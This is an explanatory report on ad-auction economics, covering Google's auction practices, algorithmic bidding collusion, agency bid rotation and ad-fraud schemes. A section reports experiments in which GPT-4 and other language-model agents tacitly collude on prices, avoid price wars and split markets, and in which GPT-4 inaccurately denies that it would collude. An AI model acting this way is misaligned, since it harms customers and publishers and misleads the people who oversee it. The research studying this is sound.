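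Reserve price optimisation (RPO) adjusts the floor instead of the fee. The seller's software predicts how much a buyer will pay and sets the floor just below that. Suppose an advertiser regularly bids $10 for a certain kind of reader, and the next-highest bid is usually $5. In a plain second-price auction, the advertiser pays $5. If the exchange uses the advertiser's past bids to set a floor of $8, the advertiser pays $8. The exchange hasn't lied, because the floor is real and was set before the bid arrived. But the advertiser's bids now help set its future prices, so it would do better to bid less than its true value, which the second-price rule is meant to make unnecessary.

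Google's internal presentation *Changes to Ad Manager auction* (January 2019) refers to "AdX/RPO floors", so Google was using RPO by then. RPO is not among the practices that Brinkema condemned, and its impropriety remains an allegation. The argument for RPO is that publishers receive more, $8 instead of $5 in this example, at least until bidders adapt.

### Bids that Google withheld or lowered

The first half of Project Bernanke was a manoeuvre that Mansour and colleagues had described in 2012. In their example, an ad network has two customers, who bid $10 and $8, and an outside bidder offers $5. The network withholds the $8 bid, wins with the $10 bid, and still charges the winner $8. According to the states that sued Google, Google Ads did this in AdX. At those prices, and ignoring fees, the publisher would get $5 instead of $8, and the other $3 would go into a pool.

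The second half was to spend the pool on auctions that Google Ads customers would otherwise have lost. Suppose a customer bids $6 and an outside buyer bids $7. Normally the outside buyer wins and pays $6. Google Ads can instead raise its customer's bid above $7, win at a price of $7, charge the customer $6 and pay the remaining dollar from the pool.

The $3 covers three such auctions. Across all four, the publishers receive $5 + 3 × $7 = $26, the same total as they would have received without Bernanke ($8 + 3 × $6). If Google spends the whole pool this way and bids stay the same, publishers as a group lose nothing. But the first publisher loses $3 to the others, and the outside buyer loses three impressions it valued more than the winners did. If Google keeps part of the pool, which is possible under the account in AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue*, publishers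 as a group lose that part.

As in the 2012 example, neither the winner nor the publisher could have spotted this from a single auction. They could have found the missing $3 only by comparing the winner's charge with the publisher's payment and then allowing for fees. The outside buyer lost later auctions to somebody who seemed to have bid more.

Google acknowledged that Bernanke existed but denies wrongdoing. According to Engadget's *Google faces more detailed allegations in updated US antitrust lawsuit*, the company said the programme improved advertisers' bids using data and strategies "available to any buyer". However, AdExchanger reports that Bernanke used information from publishers' ad servers. If outside buyers could not get the same information, Google's defence is much weaker. Brinkema's findings of illegal conduct do not rest on Bernanke, so the programme is still only alleged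 to be illegal.

From 2017, Google's Project Poirot lowered the bids that its demand-side platform, DV360, sent to exchanges other than AdX. Google had a plausible reason, because an advertiser in millions of auctions can test an exchange by varying its bids. Suppose the highest real rival bid is $5. In an honest second-price auction, the advertiser pays $5 whether it bids $10 or $8. If the exchange secretly charges 90% of the winning bid, lowering the bid from $10 to $8 cuts the price from $9 to $7.20. When prices follow bids like this over thousands of similar impressions, the advertiser should bid less. A careful exchange could still hide some cheating by inflating only a few prices.

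Brinkema found that under the first version, DV360's customers spent 9% more on AdX and 10% less on other exchanges. After a second version launched in late 2018, bids there fell by as much as 90%, so a $10 bid could arrive as $1. AdX's main competitors lost an average of 15% of their revenue from DV360. OpenX lost 40%, which contributed to its decision to lay off 45% of its staff.

Even so, Brinkema did not count Poirot as part of Google's illegal conduct. It operated in a buying tool, outside the two markets that Google had monopolised, and the evidence suggested that it was a reasonable way to protect advertisers from exchanges that ran unfair auctions. Google staff also reported in January 2019 that 99% of DV360 campaigns with fixed bids had opted in to Poirot.

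OpenX (2025) disputes the benign explanation in its own lawsuit. It argues that Poirot did not target AdX even though AdX was using reserve price optimisation. This is a good objection, because an advertiser that needs protection from prices that rise with its bids needs it on every exchange that sets prices that way. OpenX also alleges that Google concealed Poirot from it despite repeated inquiries.

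### The move to first-price auctions

Other exchanges began to abandon the second-price rule before Google did. According to Google's January 2019 presentation, Index Exchange started testing first-price auctions in November 2017 and had mostly switched. Rubicon, now called Magnite, used them for all header bidding, and PubMatic and OpenX used them for an estimated 40% to 60% of their auctions. Header bidding had put exchanges that kept the old rule at a disadvantage. Google planned to promise buyers an end to "clearing price games".

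Google announced its own switch to first-price auctions in March 2019, and by September its staff were seeking approval to complete it within two weeks. Some buyers were unprepared. In tests, outside buyers on AdX won 43% more impressions and spent 21.7% more, and Google staff expected Google's results to improve once these buyers stopped overpaying. Google offered a temporary service that converted bids for buyers who still wanted to submit second-price bids, so the company running the auction was also deciding how much those buyers should bid.

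Google ended Last Look at the same time, but it also introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges. Many publishers had set higher floors for AdX to depend less on Google or to keep out low-quality ads. For example, if a publisher's floor is $1.50 for AdX and $1 for everyone else, a rival's bid of $1.20 beats AdX's bid of $1.30, and the publisher gives up ten cents to help keep an alternative to Google in business. If the publisher must use a single floor, AdX wins when that floor is $1, and neither bid is accepted when it is $1.50.

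Google staff estimated that the new rules would cut the average floor facing Google Ads from $3.31 to $1.01. They also calculated that the full set of changes would raise publishers' revenue from this kind of sale by 1.4%, with gains for 76 of the 100 largest publishers. Google defended the rules by arguing that they simplified auctions, treated everyone equally and increased publishers' revenue.

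Brinkema rejected it and found the rules anticompetitive. The treatment was not equal, because publishers could still set higher floors for other exchanges than for AdX. One Google employee had written that the "primary objective" of the 2019 changes was to help Google's buying tools. The *Daily Mail*, for one, earned less per impression afterwards. Google's revenue estimates may well have been accurate, but they came from tests on part of its traffic, which could not show what publishers would lose over several years if competing exchanges shrank. The publishers knew about the rules and complained, but an executive at the *Daily Mail* testified that it had "very little" ability to switch to another ad server.

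### What the first-price rule left open

A first-price rule stops an exchange from inventing a second-highest bid to raise the winner's price, but not from favouring one bidder. Brinkema's Last Look example, in which AdX wins by bidding $1.01 against $1, is still possible when every winner pays its own bid, so Google had to end Last Look separately.

Outsiders also had no direct way to check that the rule had changed. In case the switch went badly, Google's January 2019 presentation proposed "continuing 2P auction under the hood for Google demand (not externally visible)", where 2P means second-price. There's no evidence that Google carried out this plan, but its staff evidently believed they could run one kind of auction for Google's customers while everyone else saw another.

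Sellers can sometimes exploit price floors too. Akbarpour and Li's result depends on bidders knowing what the item is worth to the seller if it goes unsold. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) proves that when only the seller knows this, it can always profit by breaking the rules of a revenue-maximising first-price auction in a way bidders can't detect. It does this by choosing the last bidder's floor after seeing the other bids.

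In an example with two bidders, each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $10. If the floor is *r*, a bidder with value *v* above it bids (*v*² + *r*²)/(2*v*) in equilibrium, so a higher floor produces a higher bid. A seller with no other use for the space earns the most with a floor of $5. The first bidder has a value of $8 and bids $5.56. The seller then tells the second bidder that the floor is $5.56. If the second bidder's value is $9, it now bids $6.22 instead of $5.89. If its value is below $5.56, it drops out, and the seller still has the first bid. The second bidder can't prove that the seller lied, because a seller with another use for the space worth $1.12 would honestly have chosen a floor of $5.56.

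Changing the auction without the bidders noticing is hard within a single exchange if the requests to all bidders go out at once. It is easier when auctions run one after another, as when a publisher collects header bids before calling AdX.

*Very Credible Auction* (2026) raises a related problem. Suppose an advertiser values an impression at $10 and bids $6. If the seller then asks for $7, the advertiser still gains by accepting, so its $6 bid was not a believable refusal to pay more. An ad auction leaves no time to haggle over one impression, but a similar one will soon be on sale, and the seller can raise the floor price for that one.

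Intermediaries can still take a hidden cut. Akbarpour and Li describe a middleman who earns a commission, quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked, and keeps the difference. In a first-price ad auction, a buying tool could charge its customer $5, bid $4 and keep $1. The customer pays what it offered and the exchange receives what the tool bid, so neither sees anything wrong.

### How the practices came to light

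Publishers could observe some of Google's practices for themselves. Litigation exposed much of what is known about the others.

| Practice | In use | How it became public | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Look | By 2011 | Publishers knew, and used header bidding to get around it | Found anticompetitive |
| Last Look | Until 2019 | The industry knew and had a name for it | Found anticompetitive |
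| Dynamic revenue share | After header bidding appeared | Details in evidence at the 2024 trial | Found anticompetitive |
| Reserve price optimisation | By January 2019 | Mentioned in a Google document released as a trial exhibit | Use documented, wrongdoing alleged |
| Project Poirot | From 2017 | Details in evidence at the 2024 trial | Facts established, not counted as illegal conduct |
| Unified Pricing Rules | From 2019 | Google announced them in May 2019 | Found anticompetitive |
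| Project Bernanke | In 2015 | A redaction mistake, reported in April 2021 | Existence admitted, wrongdoing alleged |

Bernanke became public by accident. ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims* reports that Google failed to black out a description of the programme in a court filing, and that *The Wall Street Journal* saw the filing before a judge let the company file a redacted version. Judges unsealed versions of the states' complaint with more details in October 2021 and January 2022, at least six years after Google began using the programme.

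Even a court that could demand documents did not get everything. Google's internal chat system deleted messages unless employees turned on the history, and Brinkema found that deletions continued after the government had begun investigating. One executive who was under orders to preserve evidence agreed with a subordinate that a topic was "too sensitive for email" and that they should use the chats instead. Employees also marked ordinary emails as confidential legal advice. Brinkema wrote that this conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she imposed none because the surviving documents and testimony were enough to hold Google liable.

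## Do bidding algorithms collude?

An auctioneer can distort an auction, and so can bidders if they hold back from competing with each other. In most cartels the sellers push prices up, but in an ad auction the bidders are the buyers, so collusion pushes prices down and the publisher earns less.

Collusion could arise in three ways. Learning algorithms might drift towards low bids without being told to. An agency that bids for several rival advertisers might hold back some of their bids. Or companies might make a deal. Researchers have so far shown algorithms drifting towards low bids in ad auctions only in simulations, but they have data on agency bidding from real auctions on Google's search engine. The best-known case of a deal is a contract between Google and Facebook, which a US court and authorities in the EU and the UK examined.

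### Two algorithms that learn to bid low

Tacit collusion means that prices stay away from the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, tested whether simple bidding software can reach this outcome on its own. They used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. The software keeps a score for each possible bid, which estimates the total profit that will follow from it. Most of the time it makes the bid with the highest score, and now and then it tries another at random. After each auction, it moves the score of the bid it made slightly towards the actual result. It needs no information about the auction's rules or the existence of a rival.

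In the main experiment, two such bidders competed for a long series of identical items, each worth $1 to both of them. They could bid any multiple of five cents from 5 to 95 cents, with ties settled at random. Each bidder saw only its own result and then updated its score:

new score = 0.95 × old score + 0.05 × (profit + 0.99 × highest score).

The 0.05 sets how fast scores change, and the 0.99 is the weight given to a dollar in the next auction relative to a dollar now. Suppose both bidders always bid 30 cents in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 70 cents when it does, an average of 35 cents per auction, so the score for 30 cents settles around $0.35/(1 − 0.99) = $35. A single win raises it to $35.02 and a single loss lowers it to $34.98, so it takes many auctions to change which bid the software scores highest.

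Competition should push both bids to 95 cents, or very close to it, under either auction rule, because a bidder can profit by slightly outbidding a rival that bids less. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations under each rule, with a million auctions in each simulation. The seller received an average of 95 cents in second-price auctions and 24 cents in first-price auctions.

The textbook account of collusion does not explain this gap. Cartel members normally keep bids low by threatening to go back to competing if anyone outbids the others. These bidders could not carry out such a threat, because their scores were their only record of past auctions. Threats would also work about equally well under both rules. With the bids allowed here, Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas imply that a threat can sustain the lowest bids if each bidder values the next auction at least 49% as much as the current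 one under the first-price rule, or at least 51% as much under the second-price rule.

Bidders can return to low bids after one of them breaks away. Suppose both are bidding 30 cents in a first-price auction and one tries 35 cents. It now wins every time and earns 65 cents, up from an average of 35, so it switches to the higher bid. The other bidder loses every auction, its scores fall, and it tries other bids until it happens to match the 35 cents. Each then earns 32.5 cents on average, less than when both bid 30. The scores for 30 cents still partly reflect those higher earnings, so both bidders eventually try it again. If they do so at about the same time, both are bidding 30 cents again.

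In a second-price auction, a bidder has no reason to keep its bid close to its rival's. If the rival bids 30 cents, the bidder pays 30 cents whether it bids 35 or 95. Both bidders climb to 95 cents and stay there. If one then tries a lower bid, the other gains nothing by following, whereas in a first-price auction it could save money by dropping to just above its rival's bid.

Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to test this explanation. When they started both bidders at 40 cents, bids in the second-price auction still rose to the competitive level, so the competitive bidding wasn't just a failure to discover low bids. Letting the software try only neighbouring bids changed little. But when they added an artificial pull towards low bids, low bids became common in both types of auction. Adding a third bidder made collusion harder to sustain in first-price auctions, but collusion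 returned when the bidders put even more weight on the future.

### A small change in feedback

When Google switched to first-price auctions in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their simulated bidders the same information. The software could then calculate what each possible bid would have earned, so it updated its score for every bid after each auction.

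In the earlier example, this feedback keeps both bidders from returning to 30 cents. While the rival bids 35 cents, a bid of 30 would earn nothing. The software now records that after each auction, so the score for 30 cents falls before both bidders can go back to it. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids in the first-price auction rose to around 90 cents.

This remedy is easy to apply, since the exchange already has the information and only has to send it. But it conflicts with a standard worry about cartels, that members use information about each other's prices to catch cheats. Banchio and Skrzypacz accept that this could happen here if bidders used software with a memory of recent auctions. Their result holds for bidders that use the information only to correct their scores.

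### Would real bidding software behave this way?

The low bids depend a good deal on how the experimenter sets up the software. The 2024 preprint of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* reproduced the original result, then changed the settings. In the original, every score starts higher than any profit the bidder could make, so that the software tries every bid before settling on one. When scores started at zero and the rate of experimentation was constant, the bidders ended up competing. Bids also rose when the software put much less weight on the future, and when the two bidders had different settings.

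The Q-learning bidder also reached competitive bids, though more slowly, when its rival used Exp3, a common learning algorithm that gradually shifts towards bids that have paid well. Most other pairings of well-known algorithms reached competitive bids too. The preprint cites a proof that a broad class of algorithms, those that rarely choose a bid with a poor average result, reaches equilibrium in this kind of auction when at least two bidders share the highest value.

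An earlier version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* concluded that algorithmic collusion is "an exception and not the rule." The more careful published version limits the finding to a stable market in which values come from the same distribution throughout, and it does not claim that collusion is unlikely in real ad markets. Collusion also depends on the algorithms having matching settings, but this offers limited reassurance because rival advertisers often use the same bidding tool. Their software may well be more alike than if each had built its own.

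A more basic objection is that the large ad platforms mostly use budget pacing, not Q-learning. Rawat ran six sets of simulations covering both kinds of bidder and some in between. One set varied ten features of Q-learning auctions together, including the learning rate, the weight bidders gave to future rewards and the number of bidders. In that set, whether the auction was first-price or second-price made almost no difference to revenue, in contrast to Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. The number of bidders had the largest effect, equal to about 11% of average revenue.

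Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used a more advanced learning algorithm that also uses information about each auction, but first-price auctions earned more under budget pacing. So an exchange that blamed low revenue on learned collusion and went back to the second-price rule could lower its revenue further if the real cause was tight budgets. Rawat deliberately leaves open why any particular bidder ends up bidding low. The simulations compare the effects of auction rules and can't show whether real bidders collude.

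Low prices can also come from the goal advertisers set. Many buying platforms compete on return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. Buying an impression worth $8 for $4 gives a return of 100%. Buying it for $2 gives 300%, even though the profit rises only from $4 to $6. A bidder judged on return therefore prefers to win impressions at low prices.

The published paper derives how much less return-maximising bidders bid than profit-maximising ones in a first-price auction. Suppose there are three bidders, whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $10, and a floor price of 50 cents. In equilibrium, a return-maximising bidder with value *v* above the floor bids *v*²/(2*v* − 0.5). For an $8 impression, it bids $4.13, while a profit-maximising bidder would bid $5.33. The publisher receives less from return-maximising bidders even though nobody has colluded,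 and the gap shrinks as more bidders join.

A publisher or regulator who sees prices fall therefore has to choose between at least three explanations, usually without knowing how much each impression was worth to each bidder, which would settle the matter. Some exchanges reported lower revenue after they moved to first-price auctions, but exchanges switched at different times, advertisers needed time to adapt, and demand was changing anyway.

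The nearest field evidence comes from shops and petrol stations, where algorithms set prices instead of bids. Rawat cites a study of German petrol stations whose margins rose by 9% to 28% after they adopted pricing algorithms, and another that estimates price increases of 10% among large online retailers. The concern therefore isn't confined to simulations, but these figures don't show which feature of the software raised prices. Petrol stations also compete with the same few neighbours every day, while most bidders for an impression don't face such a fixed set of rivals.

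### Language models that avoid price wars

Businesses are unlikely to use Q-learning because it needs long, costly training and competitors can easily exploit it. Language models avoid both problems because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested how two of them set prices when competing with each other.

Each model, a version of GPT-4, set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. It received its own sales and profits and both firms' prices from the previous 100 rounds, and it could leave notes for itself. The models could communicate only through prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to cooperate, or that the competitor was also software.

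If each unit costs $1 to produce, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. Fish and colleagues tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one set, they repeated that the model should not do anything that undermines profitability. In the other, they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. They averaged $1.69 with the instructions about selling more. With the instructions about profitability, they were higher, sometimes above $1.92, and profits were close to those of a monopoly.

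Nothing in the first set of instructions looks like an invitation to collude, and a shop owner could easily write them. Fish and colleagues asked the models given these instructions whether a lower price would lead to more sales. All of them said yes, so the extra information in the second set can't explain the difference.

Only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the models' written plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Text like this doesn't necessarily reflect what drives a model's choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether it affected prices. They went back to an earlier round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, which is small next to the monopoly mark-up of 92 cents. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount.

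The models also responded to each other's prices, but only slightly. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. Members of a cartel would also punish a price cut with cuts of their own, but this one is too small to matter much to a competitor. Prices seem to have stayed high more because the models tried to avoid a price war than because they punished each other's cuts.

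Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was $1.79, still above the competitive level. Profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, a smaller share than with GPT-4.

They also ran an experiment with first-price auctions, modelled on Banchio and Skrzypacz's. In each run, two GPT-4 bidders that valued the item equally competed in 300 auctions. One set of instructions included a true reminder that lower bids bring higher profits when they win, and the other included an equally true reminder that higher bids win more often.

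| Reminder in the instructions | Average profit per bidder, as a share of the item's value | Left for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bids mean higher profits | 11.5% | About 77% |
| Higher bids win more often | 0.6% | About 99% |

The seller's share follows from the two bidders' profits. The bidders were told the lowest bid that would have won, the same feedback that had restored competition among Q-learning bidders. Under the first reminder, they still bid well below the item's value. An exchange that relies on this feedback as a safeguard might find that it works for one kind of software but not another.

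The evidence is thin, though. Each set of instructions had only 12 runs, all from March 2024, and the GPT-5.2 test covered only pricing. A language model would also struggle to answer within the milliseconds that an ad auction allows. It is more likely to choose the goals and budgets for a faster bidder than to price each impression itself.

Other experiments differ on how easily such collusion breaks down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language models that put a high value on future profits set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 7% when the models had access to different data. Adding competitors delayed and weakened collusion, and prices never stayed high when language models competed against Q-learning software. Models that put little value on future profits priced competitively from the start.

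*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied markets where both buyers and sellers were language models. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion. Regulatory oversight reduced it, but pressure to earn more made it start sooner and go further. Real agents may well be able to message each other, and Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude.

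Telling models not to collude may not prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises a study in which a ban written into the instructions did not reduce collusion until a mechanism enforced it. It also describes an experiment in which two firms run by language models each sold two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply, which divided the market between them. A check on prices alone could miss this, because there would be no competing offer to compare them with.

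Asking the software is no more reliable, since GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

### One agency for rival advertisers

Collusion is much simpler when one firm bids for several competitors. Advertising agencies routinely do this because advertisers in the same industry often hire the same agency. *Agency Bidding in Online Advertising* (Choi and Sayedi, 2023) describes bid rotation, in which the agency decides which of its clients should bid for each impression and keeps the others out.

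In a second-price auction, an agency that holds back the lower of two clients' bids lowers the price in the same way as an ad network that hides its second-highest bid. If three advertisers value an impression at $3, $2 and $1, and the first two share an agency, the agency can cut the price from $2 to $1 by holding back the $2 bid.

Under today's first-price rule, the agency also has to lower the $3 client's bid. If it knows roughly what the others will bid, it can bid just over $1 for that client, because it knows the $2 client will stay out. The $2 client is no worse off on this impression, since it would have lost anyway. None of the agency's clients has much reason to complain, and the publisher sees an ordinary auction with two bidders.

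There is field evidence for this route. Choi and Sayedi report the findings of Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti (2021), who studied agencies that bid on Google search ads. Agencies were involved in up to 75% of the ads sold there. Between 2014 and 2017, a series of mergers brought more rival advertisers under the same agency. Decarolis and Rovigatti estimated that these mergers lowered Google's search ad revenue by 11%.

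Mergers make a useful test because they put competitors' bids under one agency's control on a known date. But the estimate is inferred from price changes, not from direct observation of agencies withholding bids. A merged agency also has more data and may bid better, which would lower prices too. The estimate also covers only search, where the auction sells a ranked list of ads. Nobody has a comparable estimate for banners on the open web, even though the buying platforms there also bid for many competitors at once.

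Publishers can make bid rotation less effective, though doing so has a downside. Choi and Sayedi give an example with three shoe brands. One sells men's shoes and bids $3 per click, one sells women's shoes and bids $4, and one sells unisex shoes and bids $2. The first two share an agency. A male reader has a 90% chance of clicking on the men's ad, 10% on the women's and 50% on the unisex ad. Showing him an ad is therefore worth $2.70 to the men's brand, 40 cents to the women's brand and $1 to the unisex brand.

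If the publisher reveals that the reader is male, the agency sends only the men's brand, which wins and pays $1 on average. If the publisher hides this, the agency can't tell which client is stronger, so it sends the women's brand, which has the higher bid per click. That brand loses to the unisex one, and the publisher receives 40 cents. The publisher gives up 60 cents on this sale, but the men's brand has lost an impression it should have won, which gives it a reason to leave the agency and bid directly.

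In Choi and Sayedi's model, the publisher earns more by hiding information when it is moderately valuable, and by sharing it when it is very valuable, despite the agency's collusion. The publisher could instead change the auction. In other work from 2020, Decarolis and colleagues found that a publisher facing such agencies earns more under a rule that charges each winner for the loss its presence causes other bidders than under the rule search engines traditionally used.

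Agencies also help publishers by handling targeting and measurement and by bringing in advertisers who would otherwise find a new site too much trouble. A publisher that drove agencies away could lose bidders, which in most of the simulations above would cost it more than a change in the auction rules.

### The deal between Google and Facebook

Companies can also limit competition by signing a contract. In the ad market, suspicion has centred on a September 2018 agreement that Google's staff called Jedi Blue.

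Facebook ran a network that placed its advertisers' ads in other companies' apps and websites. In 2017, it announced that it would support header bidding, which publishers were using to escape Google's control of the queue. A bidder of Facebook's size could have made header bidding much more attractive. The following year, Facebook agreed to bid through Open Bidding, Google's alternative, in which outside buyers send their bids to Google's servers.

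According to Texas and the other states that sued Google in December 2020, and to press reports about the contract, Facebook promised to bid in at least 90% of the auctions in which it could identify the user, and to spend up to $500 million a year by the fourth year. In return, Google gave it 300 milliseconds to respond, while other bidders typically had 160. Google also let Facebook bill publishers directly and helped it recognise users.

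The states alleged that Facebook had agreed to back away from header bidding in exchange for these advantages. They argued that the agreement was illegal because the two companies should have been competing. Google replied that Facebook was one of more than 25 partners in Open Bidding and remained free to use header bidding. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

None of the three official challenges succeeded:

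- In the US, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed the claim in September 2022. He found that the states had not plausibly shown an unlawful agreement and that both companies had ordinary business reasons for the deal. Most of the states' other claims against Google went ahead.
- The European Commission opened an investigation in March 2022 and closed it that December, because the evidence had not confirmed its concerns.
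- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own case in March 2022 and dropped it the following year without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

A seller can give a large customer better terms without colluding with it, so the case depended on what Facebook had promised to give up. Without proof of that promise, the contract looked like a volume discount, even though more time to respond is an advantage in an auction and smaller bidders had reason to resent it.

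### What competition law can reach

| Route | Evidence | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms that learn to bid low | Simulations for ad auctions, field data only for retail prices | No authority has punished it |
| One agency for rival bidders | Field data from Google search auctions | Generally treated as lawful unless the clients meant to collude |
| A deal between companies | Contracts and internal documents | Illegal if it unlawfully restrains competition |

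Whether high prices are illegal depends mainly on how they came about. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the EU treaty apply only where there is some form of agreement or coordination between firms. Two companies that independently keep their prices high have not broken either rule, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Nor do the rules cover software that reaches the same result on its own. Rawat, who reviews the legal literature, reports that no jurisdiction has penalised independent learning algorithms for tacit collusion.

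Competitors that use the same software are more exposed to antitrust liability. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian booking system had told the travel agencies using it that their discounts would be capped. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message and did not object could be presumed to have colluded. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. Lawyers call such arrangements hub-and-spoke because each competitor deals only with the company in the middle.

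An advertising agency can also be an intermediary for competing advertisers, but Choi and Sayedi describe bidding rings inside agencies as legal because the agency is a separate business that decides for itself how to bid. They say advertisers who hired an agency in order to collude would be breaking the law. That distinction depends on intent, which can't be seen in the bids. A buying platform that used one client's confidential bids to work out how low another client could bid would raise much the same question as RealPage.

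Prosecutors have begun to warn companies that they can't blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in the Department of Justice's antitrust division, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He thinks a firm should be able to explain how its pricing technology works. That standard is hard to meet with a language model, because a harmless-looking phrase in the instructions can change prices substantially.

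Several scholars want the law to examine the algorithm itself. Joseph Harrington has proposed banning designs that promote collusion, which would remove the need to prove an agreement. Jason Hartline and colleagues would audit an algorithm's record for regret, meaning the extra profit it could have made by consistently choosing differently. The Q-learning bidders would do badly on such a test because, while both were bidding 30 cents and averaging 35 cents of profit, either could have earned 65 cents by bidding 35 cents.

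However, a low regret score would not guarantee competitive prices. Rawat cites a 2025 theoretical result in which one firm uses a no-regret algorithm and the other maximises its own revenue. Prices can end up close to the monopoly level, even though neither firm threatens or punishes the other. An auditor would also need to know what each impression was worth to the bidder, and in an ad auction that value is the bidder's own estimate.

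## How do fake sites and fake audiences get paid?

Ad fraud usually fakes the impression being sold without interfering with the auction, whereas rigged auctions and colluding bidders change the impression's price. The fraudster invents a web page, a reader or both, offers the impression for sale like any other, and collects the winning bid. The industry calls these views and clicks invalid traffic, meaning traffic that does not come from a real person with real interest.

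### Why fraud pays

An advertiser that orders a million impressions relies on a report to know whether a million ads appeared. That report depends on signals from the page or device that showed the ads, and whoever controls the page or device can fake those signals.

Each purchase is also too small to be worth investigating. A billion fake impressions at $2 per thousand cost $2 million, but if thousands of advertisers share the loss, each may lose too little to notice.

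The companies between the advertiser and the site take the same percentage whether the impressions are real or fake. In the earlier example of a sale through AdX, they kept about $31 of every $100. An exchange that removes fake traffic loses its fees on that traffic at once, while buyers may be slow to notice the improvement. In AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*, the analyst Eric Seufert says that ad networks clean up their traffic very quickly once a client complains, which he takes as a sign that they knew about the problem.

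Exchanges have some reason to filter, since they can lose customers or have to refund them. In November 2026, Google began showing advertisers their credits for invalid traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as Google gives every searcher Gemini 4 Hydrogen*).

Ravi Patel, who runs a media platform, calls the open auctions "a lemon market" in Digiday's *Programmatic advertising's endless cycle of reinvention and rot*. Economists use the term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a thousand real impressions are worth $5, and buyers know that a fifth of impressions are fake but not which ones. They will pay at most $4 per thousand, so an honest publisher loses $1 per thousand to fraud. A publisher that needs $4.50 per thousand to cover its costs has to leave, which raises the share of fakes.

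Bidding software set to maximize completed purchases should learn to bid less for fake readers, because they rarely buy anything. Software set to maximize views or clicks, which are much easier to fake, lacks this protection.

### Methbot and 3ve

The site name in a bid request is whatever the seller entered, and a bidder has no time to visit the page. Aleksandr Zhukov exploited this from 2014 to 2016 through Media Methane, a company that posed as an advertising network. Other networks paid it to place ads, mostly video, on publishers' websites. Zhukov instead rented servers in data centres, loaded the ads on blank pages, and claimed the pages belonged to publishers such as *The New York Times*, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*.

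Zhukov's scheme, which the industry called Methbot, also faked the audience. His programs moved an imaginary mouse, paused videos halfway through and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Traffic from a data centre looks suspicious, so he leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely to make the servers look like computers in American homes and businesses.

In November 2018, prosecutors charged eight men over Methbot and a second scheme, 3ve, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. The people behind 3ve used a botnet, a network of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. Malware on these computers opened hidden browser windows and loaded ads on fake pages. The operators could also check whether security companies had flagged a computer for fraud.

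| | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
| Machines | More than 2,000 rented servers | More than 1.7 million infected computers |
| Site names faked | More than 6,000 publishers | More than 86,000 domains |
| Businesses paid | More than $7 million | More than $29 million |
| Money forfeited | $3.8 million ordered | $15.1 million recovered |
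| Outcome | Zhukov convicted at trial, ten years in prison | Two men pleaded guilty, a third was still at large in 2022 |

The 3ve figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. The $15.1 million recovered is about half of what businesses paid, which is a good result for a crime with servers, suspects and bank accounts in several countries. But the scheme had run for almost three years when Malaysian police arrested its leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov. He had also helped the Methbot team evade fraud-detection software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*.

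### Ads that no one can see

A real site with real readers can sell fake impressions. In ad stacking, a publisher layers several ads in one slot. The reader sees only the top one, but each counts as an impression. With five ads at $2 per thousand impressions, the publisher earns $10 for every thousand page views instead of $2.

Hidden ads are harder to detect on an infected device in someone's home, because the device has a genuine home internet address and needs no false registration. Recent schemes have infected devices before anyone buys them. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a lawsuit against the people behind a network of more than ten million devices, many of them internet-connected televisions, that came with malware installed. According to Google's complaint, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), one group ran the control servers,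 another developed the malware and put it on the devices, and another made "evil twin" copies of legitimate apps to show ads. The devices displayed hidden ads inside apps and opened hidden browser windows, according to a case study by Claremont Graduate University (2025).

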